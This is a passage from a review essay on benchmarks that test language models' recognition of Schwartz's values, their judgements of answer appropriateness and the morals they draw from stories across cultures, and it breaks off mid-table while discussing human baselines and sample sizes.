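Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues removed several of these difficulties in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026). Their test has 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's original ten values, and every text has one right answer. In one text, the writer says that people have to study and acquire knowledge on their own, and the right answer is self-direction.

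Chetvergov and colleagues started with 70,649 texts, mostly messages from datasets about sensitive topics and inappropriate remarks. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled them, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again, with the option of answering "none". The two models agreed on 14,516 of those, about a third. They agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled "power" but only 19% of those it had labelled "stimulation". From the texts on which the models agreed, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring for each value, limiting how many could come from any one source, and used the models' shared label as the reference label.

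Twelve people then labelled the texts, two people to a text, without seeing the reference labels. They had definitions and examples of the ten values, while the models had only the names of the values, in English, inside a Russian prompt. Each model had to rank its three best guesses.

Chetvergov and colleagues ran 21 models and left one out of the main analysis because it often failed to give a valid answer. The other 20 chose the reference label first in 68.3% of cases and had it among their three guesses in 89.2%. Random guessing would give 10% and 30%. Google's Gemma-4-26B did best, with 85.9% on the first guess, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 80.6%. The models named in the paper are small or medium-sized, so the leading commercial systems might well do better.

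When a model's first guess was wrong, its second or third guess was usually the reference value. About half of the wrong first guesses (50.9%) were next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle. For these, the second or third guess was correct 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% when the first guess was further away. Both rates are well above the 22% expected from picking two of the nine remaining values at random.

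### Which values models mistake for which

A table of errors can mislead if a model overuses some labels. If it answers "benevolence" whenever it is unsure, it will appear to confuse every other value with benevolence. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared the count of each confusion with the count expected from how often the model gave each wrong label overall. To estimate the expected counts, they shuffled the wrong labels among the errors 10,000 times, keeping the number of errors on each value and the total for each wrong label the same.

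Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Twenty of them are on universalism texts, and in 30 of the 100 it wrongly answers "benevolence". If the wrong labels fell at random, about 20 × 30/100 = 6 universalism texts would be labelled "benevolence" (slightly more in practice, because that answer would be correct on a benevolence text). If the model actually gives 15 universalism texts that label, it makes this mistake about two and a half times as often as expected from those totals alone.

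There are 90 possible confusions from one value to another. Sixteen occurred more often than expected even after a correction for running so many tests, and eight of these also held up consistently from model to model. The paper gives rates in both directions for these:

| Reference value | Mistaken for | How often | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
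| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Twenty models each read 100 texts per value. They mistook universalism for benevolence about 590 times, which accounts for more than half of their errors on universalism texts, but mistook benevolence for universalism only about 58 times. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions. Excitement and pleasure are hard to separate in a text about a parachute jump, so a reader would have little reason to be confident about which one the writer meant.

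To find out what leads models astray, Chetvergov and colleagues examined the 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same one of six common mistakes:

| Mistake | Texts | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 23 | Concern for everyone became care for particular people |
| Conformity read as security | 11 | The safety that a rule brings replaced the rule |
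| Security read as power | 9 | Protection looked like domination |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 9 | Signs of pleasure outweighed novelty |
| Tradition read as conformity | 8 | An inherited custom became obedience |
| Achievement read as self-direction | 2 | Working independently outweighed the goal |

Someone who tells his neighbours to keep their dogs on leads because the park rules require it is expressing conformity. If a model answers "security", its answer matches the park's reason for having the rule rather than the reason he gave.

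Vocabulary might also explain the universalism result. In everyday English, "benevolence" means kindness to anyone, while Schwartz limits it to people one is close to. "Universalism" is a technical term that few people use. A model relying on the ordinary meanings would label a plea for free school meals for every child as benevolence, and would almost never label helping one's sister as universalism. That would produce this lopsided pattern even if the model understood every text. The human annotators had definitions to prevent such misunderstandings. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that definitions might change which values models confuse, and rerunning the test with definitions would be an easy way to find out.

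Models differed greatly in how often they confused particular pairs of values. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so anyone who uses a model to label values has to check that model itself.

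### How the errors shift a profile

Researchers often add up value labels to describe what a person, party or newspaper cares about. If a model's errors cancelled out, the totals would still be right. They didn't cancel out here. These are the shares of Schwartz's four broader groups, with hedonism counted under openness to change:

| Group | Reference labels | Models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 30.1% | 35.0% |
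| Self-enhancement | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Conservation | 29.9% | 26.9% |
| Self-transcendence | 20.0% | 18.2% |

The models' labels made the writers seem more independent and adventurous, and less attached to order and custom, than the reference labels did. The most common confusion, between universalism and benevolence, does not contribute to this shift because both values belong to self-transcendence. Confusing tradition, conformity and security with one another does not contribute either, because all three belong to conservation. The shift comes from mistakes that cross from one group to another, which are individually less common but together make up 55.5% of the errors.

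The common confusions do matter a great deal when the ten values are treated separately. Universalism was the right answer for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' answers. A researcher using these models could conclude that people care little about humanity at large when the models had only labeled that concern as a different value.

### Does the best model beat people?

Individual people chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, and Gemma-4-26B chose it 85.9% of the time, but this isn't a fair test of whether the model recognises values better than people do. Two models chose the reference labels, and a text was included only if they agreed on its label and ranked it among the clearest examples. If language models share a way of reading certain texts that people don't, this raises the model's score. For 50 of the 1,000 texts, neither person chose the reference label,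 and for 13 of these, both people chose the same other value.

A fairer question is whether the model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The two people who labelled each text gave the same answer 62.4% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues don't report how often Gemma agreed with these people, but their totals imply a minimum of about 64%. People chose the reference label in 1,561 of their 2,000 judgements, and Gemma missed it on 141 texts. Even if both people chose it on all 141 of those texts, which would remove 282 matches, Gemma and a person still gave the same answer in 1,279 judgements.

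So Gemma agreed with the average annotator about as often as another annotator did, or more often. This is a good result, especially without definitions, but it doesn't show that Gemma reads better than people. If seven readers in ten would call a text benevolent and three would call it universalist, two readers picked at random agree 58% of the time. Someone who always gives the majority answer agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, but the minority may have read the text just as carefully. The choice of texts also favours models, because it removed those on which models tend to disagree but not those on which people do.

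The average model did less well. Both people chose the reference label for 611 texts, which are presumably the clearest to human readers. The 20 models averaged 70.6% accuracy on these texts and 68.3% on the whole test, so doubtful reference labels can explain only a small part of their errors. All eight consistent confusions also remained when Chetvergov and colleagues limited the analysis to these texts.

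### Judging whether an answer is acceptable

In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and gender equality. They used Schwartz's values to help group the subjects, but the model's task is to judge whether each answer is appropriate, not to name a value.

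Appropriateness is harder to define than recognition because it needs a standard of what is acceptable. Annotators first decided whether the question was a matter of consensus, with a settled legal, scientific or ethical view, or a matter of pluralism, on which people reasonably differ. Answers to consensus questions had to uphold the settled view and not excuse misconduct. Answers to pluralism questions had to respect local law and feeling, include the missing perspectives and avoid pushing one side. Annotators also checked each sentence for invented facts, insults, dangerous advice and needlessly provocative examples. They rated an answer inappropriate if it failed on any of these points.

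Two native speakers of each language did the labelling, and a third settled disagreements. Chen and colleagues then had five models recheck the answers that people had approved, and sent an answer back for review if at least four models objected. They also aimed for 60% of the pairs to be ones on which three models had disagreed. The Russian test kept only texts on which models agreed, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores which task is harder in general.

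Ten leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 judged whether answers in X-Value were appropriate, first with only a definition of the task and then with the annotators' full list of checks. Their accuracy was 69% to 76% with the definition and 74% to 83% with the checks. The published scores imply that about 65% of the answers are inappropriate, so these results are only modestly better than those of a program that rejected every answer.

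It is more informative to look at acceptable and unacceptable answers separately. The last column below is the average of the two columns before it, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%:

| Model | Instructions | Accuracy | Acceptable answers passed | Unacceptable answers caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Definition | 69.8% | 92.3% | 57.5% | 74.9% |
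| GPT-5.2 | Full checks | 74.5% | 36.9% | 94.9% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Definition | 76.2% | 89.5% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full checks | 81.7% | 57.8% | 94.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Definition | 69.9% | 93.9% | 56.9% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Full checks | 82.6% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | Definition | 69.7% | 97.0% | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | Full checks | 81.5% | 87.7% | 78.0% | 82.9% |

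The checks raised every model's accuracy, but for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 they did so mainly by making the models reject more answers. With the checks, GPT-5.2 rejected nearly two thirds of the acceptable answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus got better at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Many errors came from misjudging whether a question had a consensus answer or called for several views. One Urdu question asks whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. The annotators passed an answer that rejected the idea, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed it for leaving out the conservative religious view, as though the matter were open. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake with Spanish answers on reproductive rights, which the annotators treated as settled. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.5-Plus tended to make the opposite mistake. They passed Indonesian answers that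 conceded that clearing all indigenous forests would boost the economy before arguing against it, while the annotators failed those answers for the opening concession.

In cases like these, a model may understand what an answer says and still be marked wrong because it disagrees with the annotators about which questions are settled. On reproductive rights, for example, two or three annotators can't represent all of the some twenty Spanish-speaking countries, whose abortion laws range from permissive to near-total bans. X-Value scores therefore mix recognising a value with sharing the annotators' judgement about it. This makes X-Value useful to a company that wants a model to apply such rules to its own content, but a low score is weak evidence that a model can't recognise which values a text expresses.

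## Comparing models' story morals with those of readers in different cultures

In one of Aesop's fables, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders*, use this example to show that different readers can draw different morals from the same story. A moral here is a short, general statement of a story's lesson. They collected morals from readers in 14 countries instead of writing an answer key, then tested whether models' morals resembled the readers' and varied as much as theirs did.

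A model fails on CQ-Bench by giving a wrong answer, but it can fall short on a test like Wu and Piper's by giving nearly the same answer to everybody, even if every answer is sensible.

### Tests with one correct moral

Earlier tests had answer keys. For *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, Guan, Liu and Huang (2022) took 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English stories from websites and paired each with its moral. In one task, a model had to pick a story's moral from five options, four of which came from stories on other topics. The best models they trained got 72.7% right in Chinese and 67.4% in English, while people got 95% and 96%.

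In another task, the model chose between the real moral and a copy in which a program had replaced one word with its opposite, such as "unity is strength" and "unity is weakness". A model that never saw the story got about 72% right, because many of the altered morals sound wrong even without the story. CQ-Bench's random attitudes are meant to prevent this kind of guessing. Guan and colleagues also had models write morals for stories and stories for morals. *Same Lesson, Different Story* describes a later version of the story-writing task, in which four models wrote stories from proverbs in several languages.

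By 2024, large language models could write plausible morals for texts in languages such as English and Chinese. Wu and Piper credit this finding partly to Hobson and colleagues (2024), who used models to identify the morals of stories.

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, returned to multiple choice but made the wrong answers harder. They collected 709 fables and short stories, mostly Western, and gave each one four false morals:

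- the moral of another fable, with similar characters where possible
- the moral of a third fable, with traits of this fable's characters worked into it
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from the characters' traits alone
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from the opening of the story

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 84.8%. Nearly every model's most common error was choosing the moral based on the story's opening. When Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "none of the other options", no model scored above 30.1%. In about a fifth of its errors on this version, GPT-4o picked a moral that it had called false when asked about it separately. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell from 84.0% to 71.7% when the researchers swapped the characters and added new traits and empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact". The model may have relied partly on its memory of well-known fables.

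Even fables, which people tell to teach a moral, don't always have just one. After two annotators had checked each fable, Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced a moral or a wrong answer option in 152 of them. Some of the original morals were replaced because they reflected outdated values, though readers in another century might have kept them.

Three models also wrote their own morals for the fables, which annotators rated 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 on average. A program scored how similar each moral was to the official one. These scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' ratings (0.28 to 0.35), so a moral can evidently be good without resembling the official one.

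### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper took a Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Korea, Brazil and Hungary. They used translation software to put every summary into all 14 languages, making 196 versions. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 morals. They recruited these readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and chose people who were fluent in the language and lived in a matching region.

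Seven models then wrote one moral for each version. Two were commercial, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and five were smaller open models. Newer systems have since overtaken all seven. Each model was prompted to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the country in question.

Wu and Piper compared morals using programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two morals as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They used three such programs to reduce the influence of any one of them.

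This measure is better at detecting a shared subject than a shared opinion. One reader wrote that the meaning of life comes from one's passions, and another that the search for the meaning of life is nonlinear. The two morals scored 0.83, although they share little beyond their subject.

### How much readers differed

Before comparing people with models, Wu and Piper checked whether machine translation had affected the morals readers gave for the stories. They found no significant difference between how similar the morals were for pairs who had read a story in its original language and for pairs who had read translations (p = 0.213). This is only weak evidence that translation had no effect, because the standard error was 0.021. The test could easily have missed an effect of up to about 0.04, several times the size of the cultural difference they later looked for.

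To measure that difference, they compared readers of the same language with readers of different languages. Morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and morals in the same language averaged 0.011 higher. The p-value was 0.054, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. An appendix table gives nearly the same difference, 0.010, but with a p-value of 0.005. Both p-values are probably too small, because each moral appears in 41 pairs and the analysis doesn't account for those pairs sharing a moral.

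The difference is tiny, whatever its statistical significance. A Hungarian reader's moral was almost as different from another Hungarian's as from a Brazilian's. The similarity of individual pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a random same-language pair would be more similar than a random mixed pair only about 52% of the time.

The result doesn't show that culture has little effect on how people read. Someone who lives in Brazil and is fluent in Portuguese may have grown up elsewhere, and Portuguese and Arabic are spoken in many countries that the study didn't cover. A plot summary of a few hundred words also leaves out most of a novel's tone and detail, where cultural differences in reading may show most. With one novel per country, a few unusual plots could affect the result. Wu and Piper warn against drawing conclusions about particular cultures from their data.

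### Close to every reader, alike in every language

The table shows how similar each model's morals were to those of people who had read the same version, and how similar they were to the same model's morals in other languages:

| Source of the moral | Similarity to readers of the same version | Similarity across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 0.429 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.473 | 0.571 |
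| GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.677 |
| Phi3 3.8B | 0.403 | 0.587 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.402 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.343 | 0.559 |
| Aya 35B | 0.340 | 0.561 |
| Aya 8B | 0.340 | 0.541 |

The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to individual readers' morals than the readers' morals were to each other. When Wu and Piper adjusted for the length of the morals, the difference shrank to 0.035 for Gemini and 0.019 for GPT-4o but remained statistically significant. The morals from the five smaller models were further from readers' morals than the readers' morals were from each other.

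The morals from all seven models varied less across languages than people's did. The paper's main text lists two small models as exceptions, but the full results in its appendix don't show any. For one of the novels, a Dutch detective story, Wu and Piper counted the word "justice" in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and 7 of Gemini's, but in only one of a sample of 14 human morals, one from each language. Other readers concluded that even experienced people can make mistakes, or that it isn't always good to reveal the truth.

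A model can be closer to readers than they are to each other and still miss how they differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose we could place every moral for the ant fable on a scale from 0 (hard work deserves its reward) to 10 (those with plenty should share). Three readers in country A are at 1, 3 and 5, and three in country B are at 5, 7 and 9. One model answers 5 in both countries. Another gives each country's own average, 3 in A and 7 in B.

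| Comparison | Average distance within a country | Distance between the countries' average answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with each other | 2.67 | 4 |
| Readers with the model that always answers 5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Readers with the model that answers 3 and 7 | 1.33 | 4 |

(The last column gives the distance between the readers' own averages in the first row, and between the model's two answers in the other rows.)

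The model that always answers 5 is closer to the readers than they are to each other, because 5 is in the middle of their answers. No other single answer would be closer to all six. The model would therefore score higher than a typical human reader on a test that measured only closeness to individual readers, even though its answers show no difference between the countries.

The other model is even closer to readers and keeps the difference, so a model's morals can be both close to readers' and varied. The real results also suggest this, since Gemini's morals were about as close to readers' as GPT-4o's but varied considerably more from language to language.

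Models may also resemble people less when those people aren't taking part in a study. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that models picked out in 120 web documents with 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made in them for their own reasons. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other, but models agreed with one another up to 4.4 times as much as readers did. They argue that crowdworkers given a model's instructions are in effect following its prompt, which makes them an artificial standard of comparison. Their result doesn't contradict Wu and Piper's, because highlighting a sentence is a different task from stating a lesson. It does suggest that paid readers who all answer the same question may be a poor guide to how people read on their own.

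### One model against many people

Wu and Piper compared each model with itself but each person with other people. Suppose one well-travelled woman read the Dutch detective story in 14 languages and wrote a moral each time, trying to answer as a local would. Her own style and interests would probably make her morals more alike than those of 14 strangers, but we wouldn't conclude that she was insensitive to culture.

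The human results make this problem worse, because nearly all the variation among readers was between individuals. Similarity differed by only about 0.01 between same-language and mixed-language pairs. A model could reproduce that cultural difference exactly and still produce far more uniform morals than a group of people. To test for this difference, Wu and Piper would need several morals from each model for each version, as they had from people. They could then check whether a model's morals in the same language were more similar to each other than to its morals in other languages. The experiment shows that each model gives a narrower range of morals than a group of people does, but not that the models ignore culture.

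The instructions may also have narrowed the range of morals the models gave. The prompt asked models for a moral reflecting values that are "widely accepted in your culture", which encourages a conventional answer, while the human readers were asked only for the story's central lesson.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, show how much the one-against-many comparison matters. They gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models and compared the answers with those that volunteers had written for the same prompts. They measured similarity within each language:

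| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers is 0.200. It falls to 0.093 when the models' answers come from different models. Models therefore still seem less varied than people, but comparing one model with many people roughly doubles the apparent difference. Basque was the only one of the 13 languages in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

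Davey and colleagues made the lopsided comparison on purpose. Most people hear from many others but consult the same model, so a model that gives everyone similar answers could narrow what they think, even if other models would answer differently. This is a good reason to care about the larger gap, though it concerns variety in general rather than culture.

More variety isn't always better. The smallest models in Davey and colleagues' study seemed unusually diverse in some languages, but much of their output was incoherent. For example, Phi3's Arabic moral for the Dutch detective story begins "Sweetness attracts the enemy", which a reader is unlikely to have written. Some of the variety among human morals may also be of little value, since people who skim a summary and write whatever comes to mind will differ from one another too.

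The morals a model draws from stories should also differ between languages in the same ways that readers' do. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. Wu and Piper's test measures only how much a model's morals vary, so a model could do well on it by varying at random. A stricter test would check whether a model's morals for each language are closer to those of that language's readers than to those of other readers.

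### AI-written answers among the human ones

Comparing people with models makes sense only if people wrote the human morals, so Wu and Piper asked participants not to use AI. They then checked by hand any morals that were unusually similar to the models' morals, and replaced about 12% of the human morals.

This method risks removing the people who read stories the way models do. One discarded moral was "Violence and revenge can lead to everyone's downfall", which many people could have written without help. Removing such morals makes people look less like models, and probably more varied. To check how much this mattered, Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back and repeated the comparisons between people and models. The results had the same direction and about the same size, so their main findings don't depend on discarding those morals.

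The check can't rule out that some AI-written morals went undetected. Any that remained would tend to make the readers' morals look more like the models' and more like each other. The true difference in variety between readers' and models' morals could therefore be larger than the published one, and the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini could be less similar to readers' than they seem.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gives some idea of how common the problem is. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked another 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI and flagged none of them, though with so few people the true rate could still have been a few per cent. All the participants lived in the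 United States, and Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI. But many of the morals Wu and Piper discarded were probably genuine if their readers behaved similarly.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. This suits a study of story morals because it flags answers by how people entered them rather than by what they said, so a commonplace thought that someone typed out wouldn't look suspicious. Preventing people from pasting text is less promising because, on Mechanical Turk, it reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

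### Which morals readers preferred

Wu and Piper also asked readers in all 14 languages to compare morals. Each person read one of five story summaries and, for several pairs of morals, chose the one that better captured a central lesson of the story. The human-written morals came from people who had read either the same story or a different one, and who belonged either to the reader's own culture or to another. Three readers made each of ten kinds of comparison for every summary and language, giving 2,100 judgements (5 × 14 × 10 × 3).

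Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story in question, which shows that the morals weren't just truisms that would suit any story. They slightly preferred morals by people from their own culture. This fits the small difference in the similarity test, but may understate the cultural difference. Wu and Piper translated every moral into another language before translating it into the reader's, so that local phrasing wouldn't reveal its origin, and this may have removed some of what made it local.

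In every condition, readers preferred the model's moral to the human one, even when a person from their own culture had written the human one. All the model morals in the survey came from GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for other models.

The ant example suggests one reason for this preference. A moral near the middle of the range will suit many readers fairly well, while a moral from one randomly chosen person may suit only a few. Style probably matters too. One reader's whole moral for the Dutch detective story was that selflessness means a lot. GPT-4o's morals are longer and more polished, so a reader who agrees with neither moral might still prefer GPT-4o's. If Wu and Piper had asked a second person to polish each human moral, they could have estimated how much of the preference was due to the writing.

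Even if each reader prefers GPT-4o's moral to a stranger's, the model's less varied morals may still leave readers as a group with a narrower set of ideas about what the story means.

### Which values the morals expressed

Finally, Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini code every moral for Schwartz's ten values. A moral could express several values or none. The table gives the share of morals that each coding model found to express some of these values:

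| Value | People's morals, coded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's morals, coded by GPT-4o | People's morals, coded by Gemini | GPT-4o's morals, coded by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 44.9% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 64.8% |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 33.2% | 29.3% | 41.3% |
| Achievement | 3.6% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Hedonism | 3.1% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
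| Power | 2.7% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Average number of values per moral (all ten) | 0.83 | 1.74 | 2.41 | 2.91 |

Wu and Piper conclude that models overrepresent common values, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresent power, achievement and hedonism, which are rarer and more contested. The figures support the claim of underrepresentation for hedonism and power, although GPT-4o wrote only 196 morals, so the 1.5% and 2.0% for power amount to three and four morals. The evidence for achievement is mixed, because Gemini found it more often in GPT-4o's morals than in people's.

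The two coding models differed greatly in how readily they coded a moral as expressing a value. GPT-4o found an average of 0.83 values in each human moral, so it found none in at least 17% of them. Gemini found almost three times as many values in the same morals. The two models agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no judgements, and in nearly all the others Gemini marked a value as present and GPT-4o did not.

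Both coders assigned more values of most kinds to GPT-4o's morals than to people's, which explains much of the apparent excess of common values. We can adjust for this by dividing each value's percentage by the total for all ten values. Security then makes up 21% of the values in people's morals and 26% of those in GPT-4o's when GPT-4o is the coder. The shares are 27% and 25% when Gemini is the coder, so the excess disappears. Self-direction's share is still about five percentage points higher in GPT-4o's morals under both coders.

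GPT-4o also found about twice as many values in its own morals as in people's, while Gemini found only about 1.2 times as many. GPT-4o may recognise values more readily in wording like its own, which would resemble the bias Pombal and colleagues found in models that grade their own answers. Human coders who didn't know who wrote each moral could settle whether GPT-4o's morals express more values or only express them in words that a language model readily labels.

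## Setting a human baseline

Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models reach the human level in value selection but fall short of it in attitude detection. In Wu and Piper's study, GPT-4o's morals were closer to readers' morals than the readers' morals were to each other. The two studies compare models with people in different ways, and a model can be above the human level on one kind of comparison and below it on another, so Wu and Piper's result does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o is better than human readers.

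### What "human-level" can mean

Suppose the assigned value of an invented story is agreement with "Work is a duty towards society". Ten people read the story. Four answer "agree" and six answer "neither". We can compare a reader's answer with the reference label, with another reader's answer, or with the consensus, meaning the most common answer among the other nine. We can also compare a model's answer with each of these:

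| Compared with | Average reader | Model that answers "neither" | Model that answers "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label ("agree") | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| One reader | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Consensus | 60% | 100% | 0% |

(The 47% comes from the 45 possible pairs of readers, of whom 21 pairs give the same answer.)

CQ-Bench scores models and human readers against the same reference labels, so a human-level model recovers the assigned value as often as readers do. This is the right comparison as long as the labels are sound. But most readers miss the assigned value here, which may mean that the stories don't convey it clearly. A model that recovers it may do so only because it has the same tendencies as the model that wrote the story.

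If the standard is another reader, a model is at human level when it could replace one person in the group without lowering the group's agreement. On the Russian texts labelled with Schwartz's values, people matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time but matched each other only 62.4% of the time. A model that matched both the reference labels and individual people 70% of the time would therefore score below people when compared with the reference labels, but above them when compared with other readers.

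If the standard is the consensus, a human-level model predicts a group's answer as well as a member of the group does. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the best possible annotator always gives the majority answer, or the average if the answers are ratings. Few people always answer that way, so a model that does will look better than human. Omar and colleagues point out that a person wouldn't score 100% against a majority label, so a model's score of 75% is hard to interpret until we know what a person would score.

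An average also hides differences between people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. A system above the median and one at the 99th percentile could both be called human-level, but the first is only sure to outperform half of the sample, while the second can match almost anyone in it.

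### CQ-Bench's three readers

For its human baseline, CQ-Bench had three people read 25 stories, which took five to six hours in total. Their average scores were 0.689 on attitude detection and 0.768 on value selection.

The 500 stories in the main set have 1,665 attitude questions, or 3.33 per story, so 25 stories have about 83. If we treat F1 as accuracy and imagine that one reader answered 83 unrelated questions, the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

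√(0.689 × 0.311 / 83) ≈ 0.051

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.10 either way, so the human score could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.79. The scores of o1 (0.622), DeepSeek-R1 (0.635) and o3-mini (0.661) all fall in that range.

This calculation is approximate. Using three readers averages out some individual mistakes, but the questions aren't independent, because one confusing story can cause several wrong answers. If answers about the same story had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the margin would grow to about 0.12.

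The 25 stories used for value selection have about 105 right answers, and the same calculation gives a margin of 0.08. The human score could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.85. The best model scored 0.819, so people might be well behind the leading models or slightly ahead of them. Both the shortfall in attitude detection and the parity in value selection are uncertain. The parity is the weaker claim because it is easy to miss a real difference in a small sample.

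The readers' scores also varied widely. Liu and colleagues mention that some people reached 80% in attitude detection while others were closer to 50%. On 83 questions, that is a difference of about 25 right answers, which is too large to be due to chance. Choosing different readers could therefore have changed the average considerably. Three readers are too few to estimate the average person's score. If their scores were 0.50, 0.77 and 0.80, which average 0.69, and we treated them as a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from 0.28 to above 1.

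The 25 stories might have been unusually easy or hard, so the models' scores on the same stories would be useful, but the paper doesn't give them. The models' attitude detection and value selection scores come from the full set, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 25 stories used to test o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on value extraction were the ones that people read. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how models understand sound, has a better comparison. In that study, 24 people answered questions from a sample of 640, and the researchers scored the models on the same 640 questions and combined the scores in the same way.

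### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose people would really score 0.69 and a model 0.64, and each answers a separate set of questions. The number of questions that each side needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.69 × 0.31 + 0.64 × 0.36] / 0.05² ≈ 1,400

The value 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference, if it exists, at 80%. At 3.33 questions per story, 1,400 questions require about 420 stories, roughly 17 times as many as the three participants read.

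People and models can manage with fewer questions if they answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason, and the same logic applies to a model and a person. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to separate them. If d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right, the number needed is

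n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Questions that only one of them gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1,400 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 15% | 460 |

The top row assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the person's, in which case giving both the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. In practice, both probably struggle with the same vague stories, so sharing questions should reduce that number substantially. With only 83 shared questions and a d of 25%, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.15 or more, which is much larger than any of the gaps between people and the leading models.

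Models add noise of their own because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually matters more than the choice of questions when comparing models. Averaging several answers to each question removes much of this noise. Comparisons between models are often unreliable too. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

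### A thousand readers of social media posts

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of how people recognise values. They had no reference labels, so they compared each person's judgements with those of other people, the consensus and models.

First, 281 American users of the social network X installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their feeds. GPT-4o filtered out posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for the workplace, and helped select a sample in which the rarer values were better represented. Then 1,079 other Americans each rated 30 posts on how strongly they expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values, from 0 to 6. In total, they rated 5,211 different posts, with typically about six people rating each one.

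The raters first practised on four posts written to express particular values, and couldn't continue until they gave the right answers. They then took a test of four more posts and had to get at least two right. The pass mark was fairly low, but many annotators get less preparation than this.

For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared two sets of nineteen ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the values from most to least strongly expressed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

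| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
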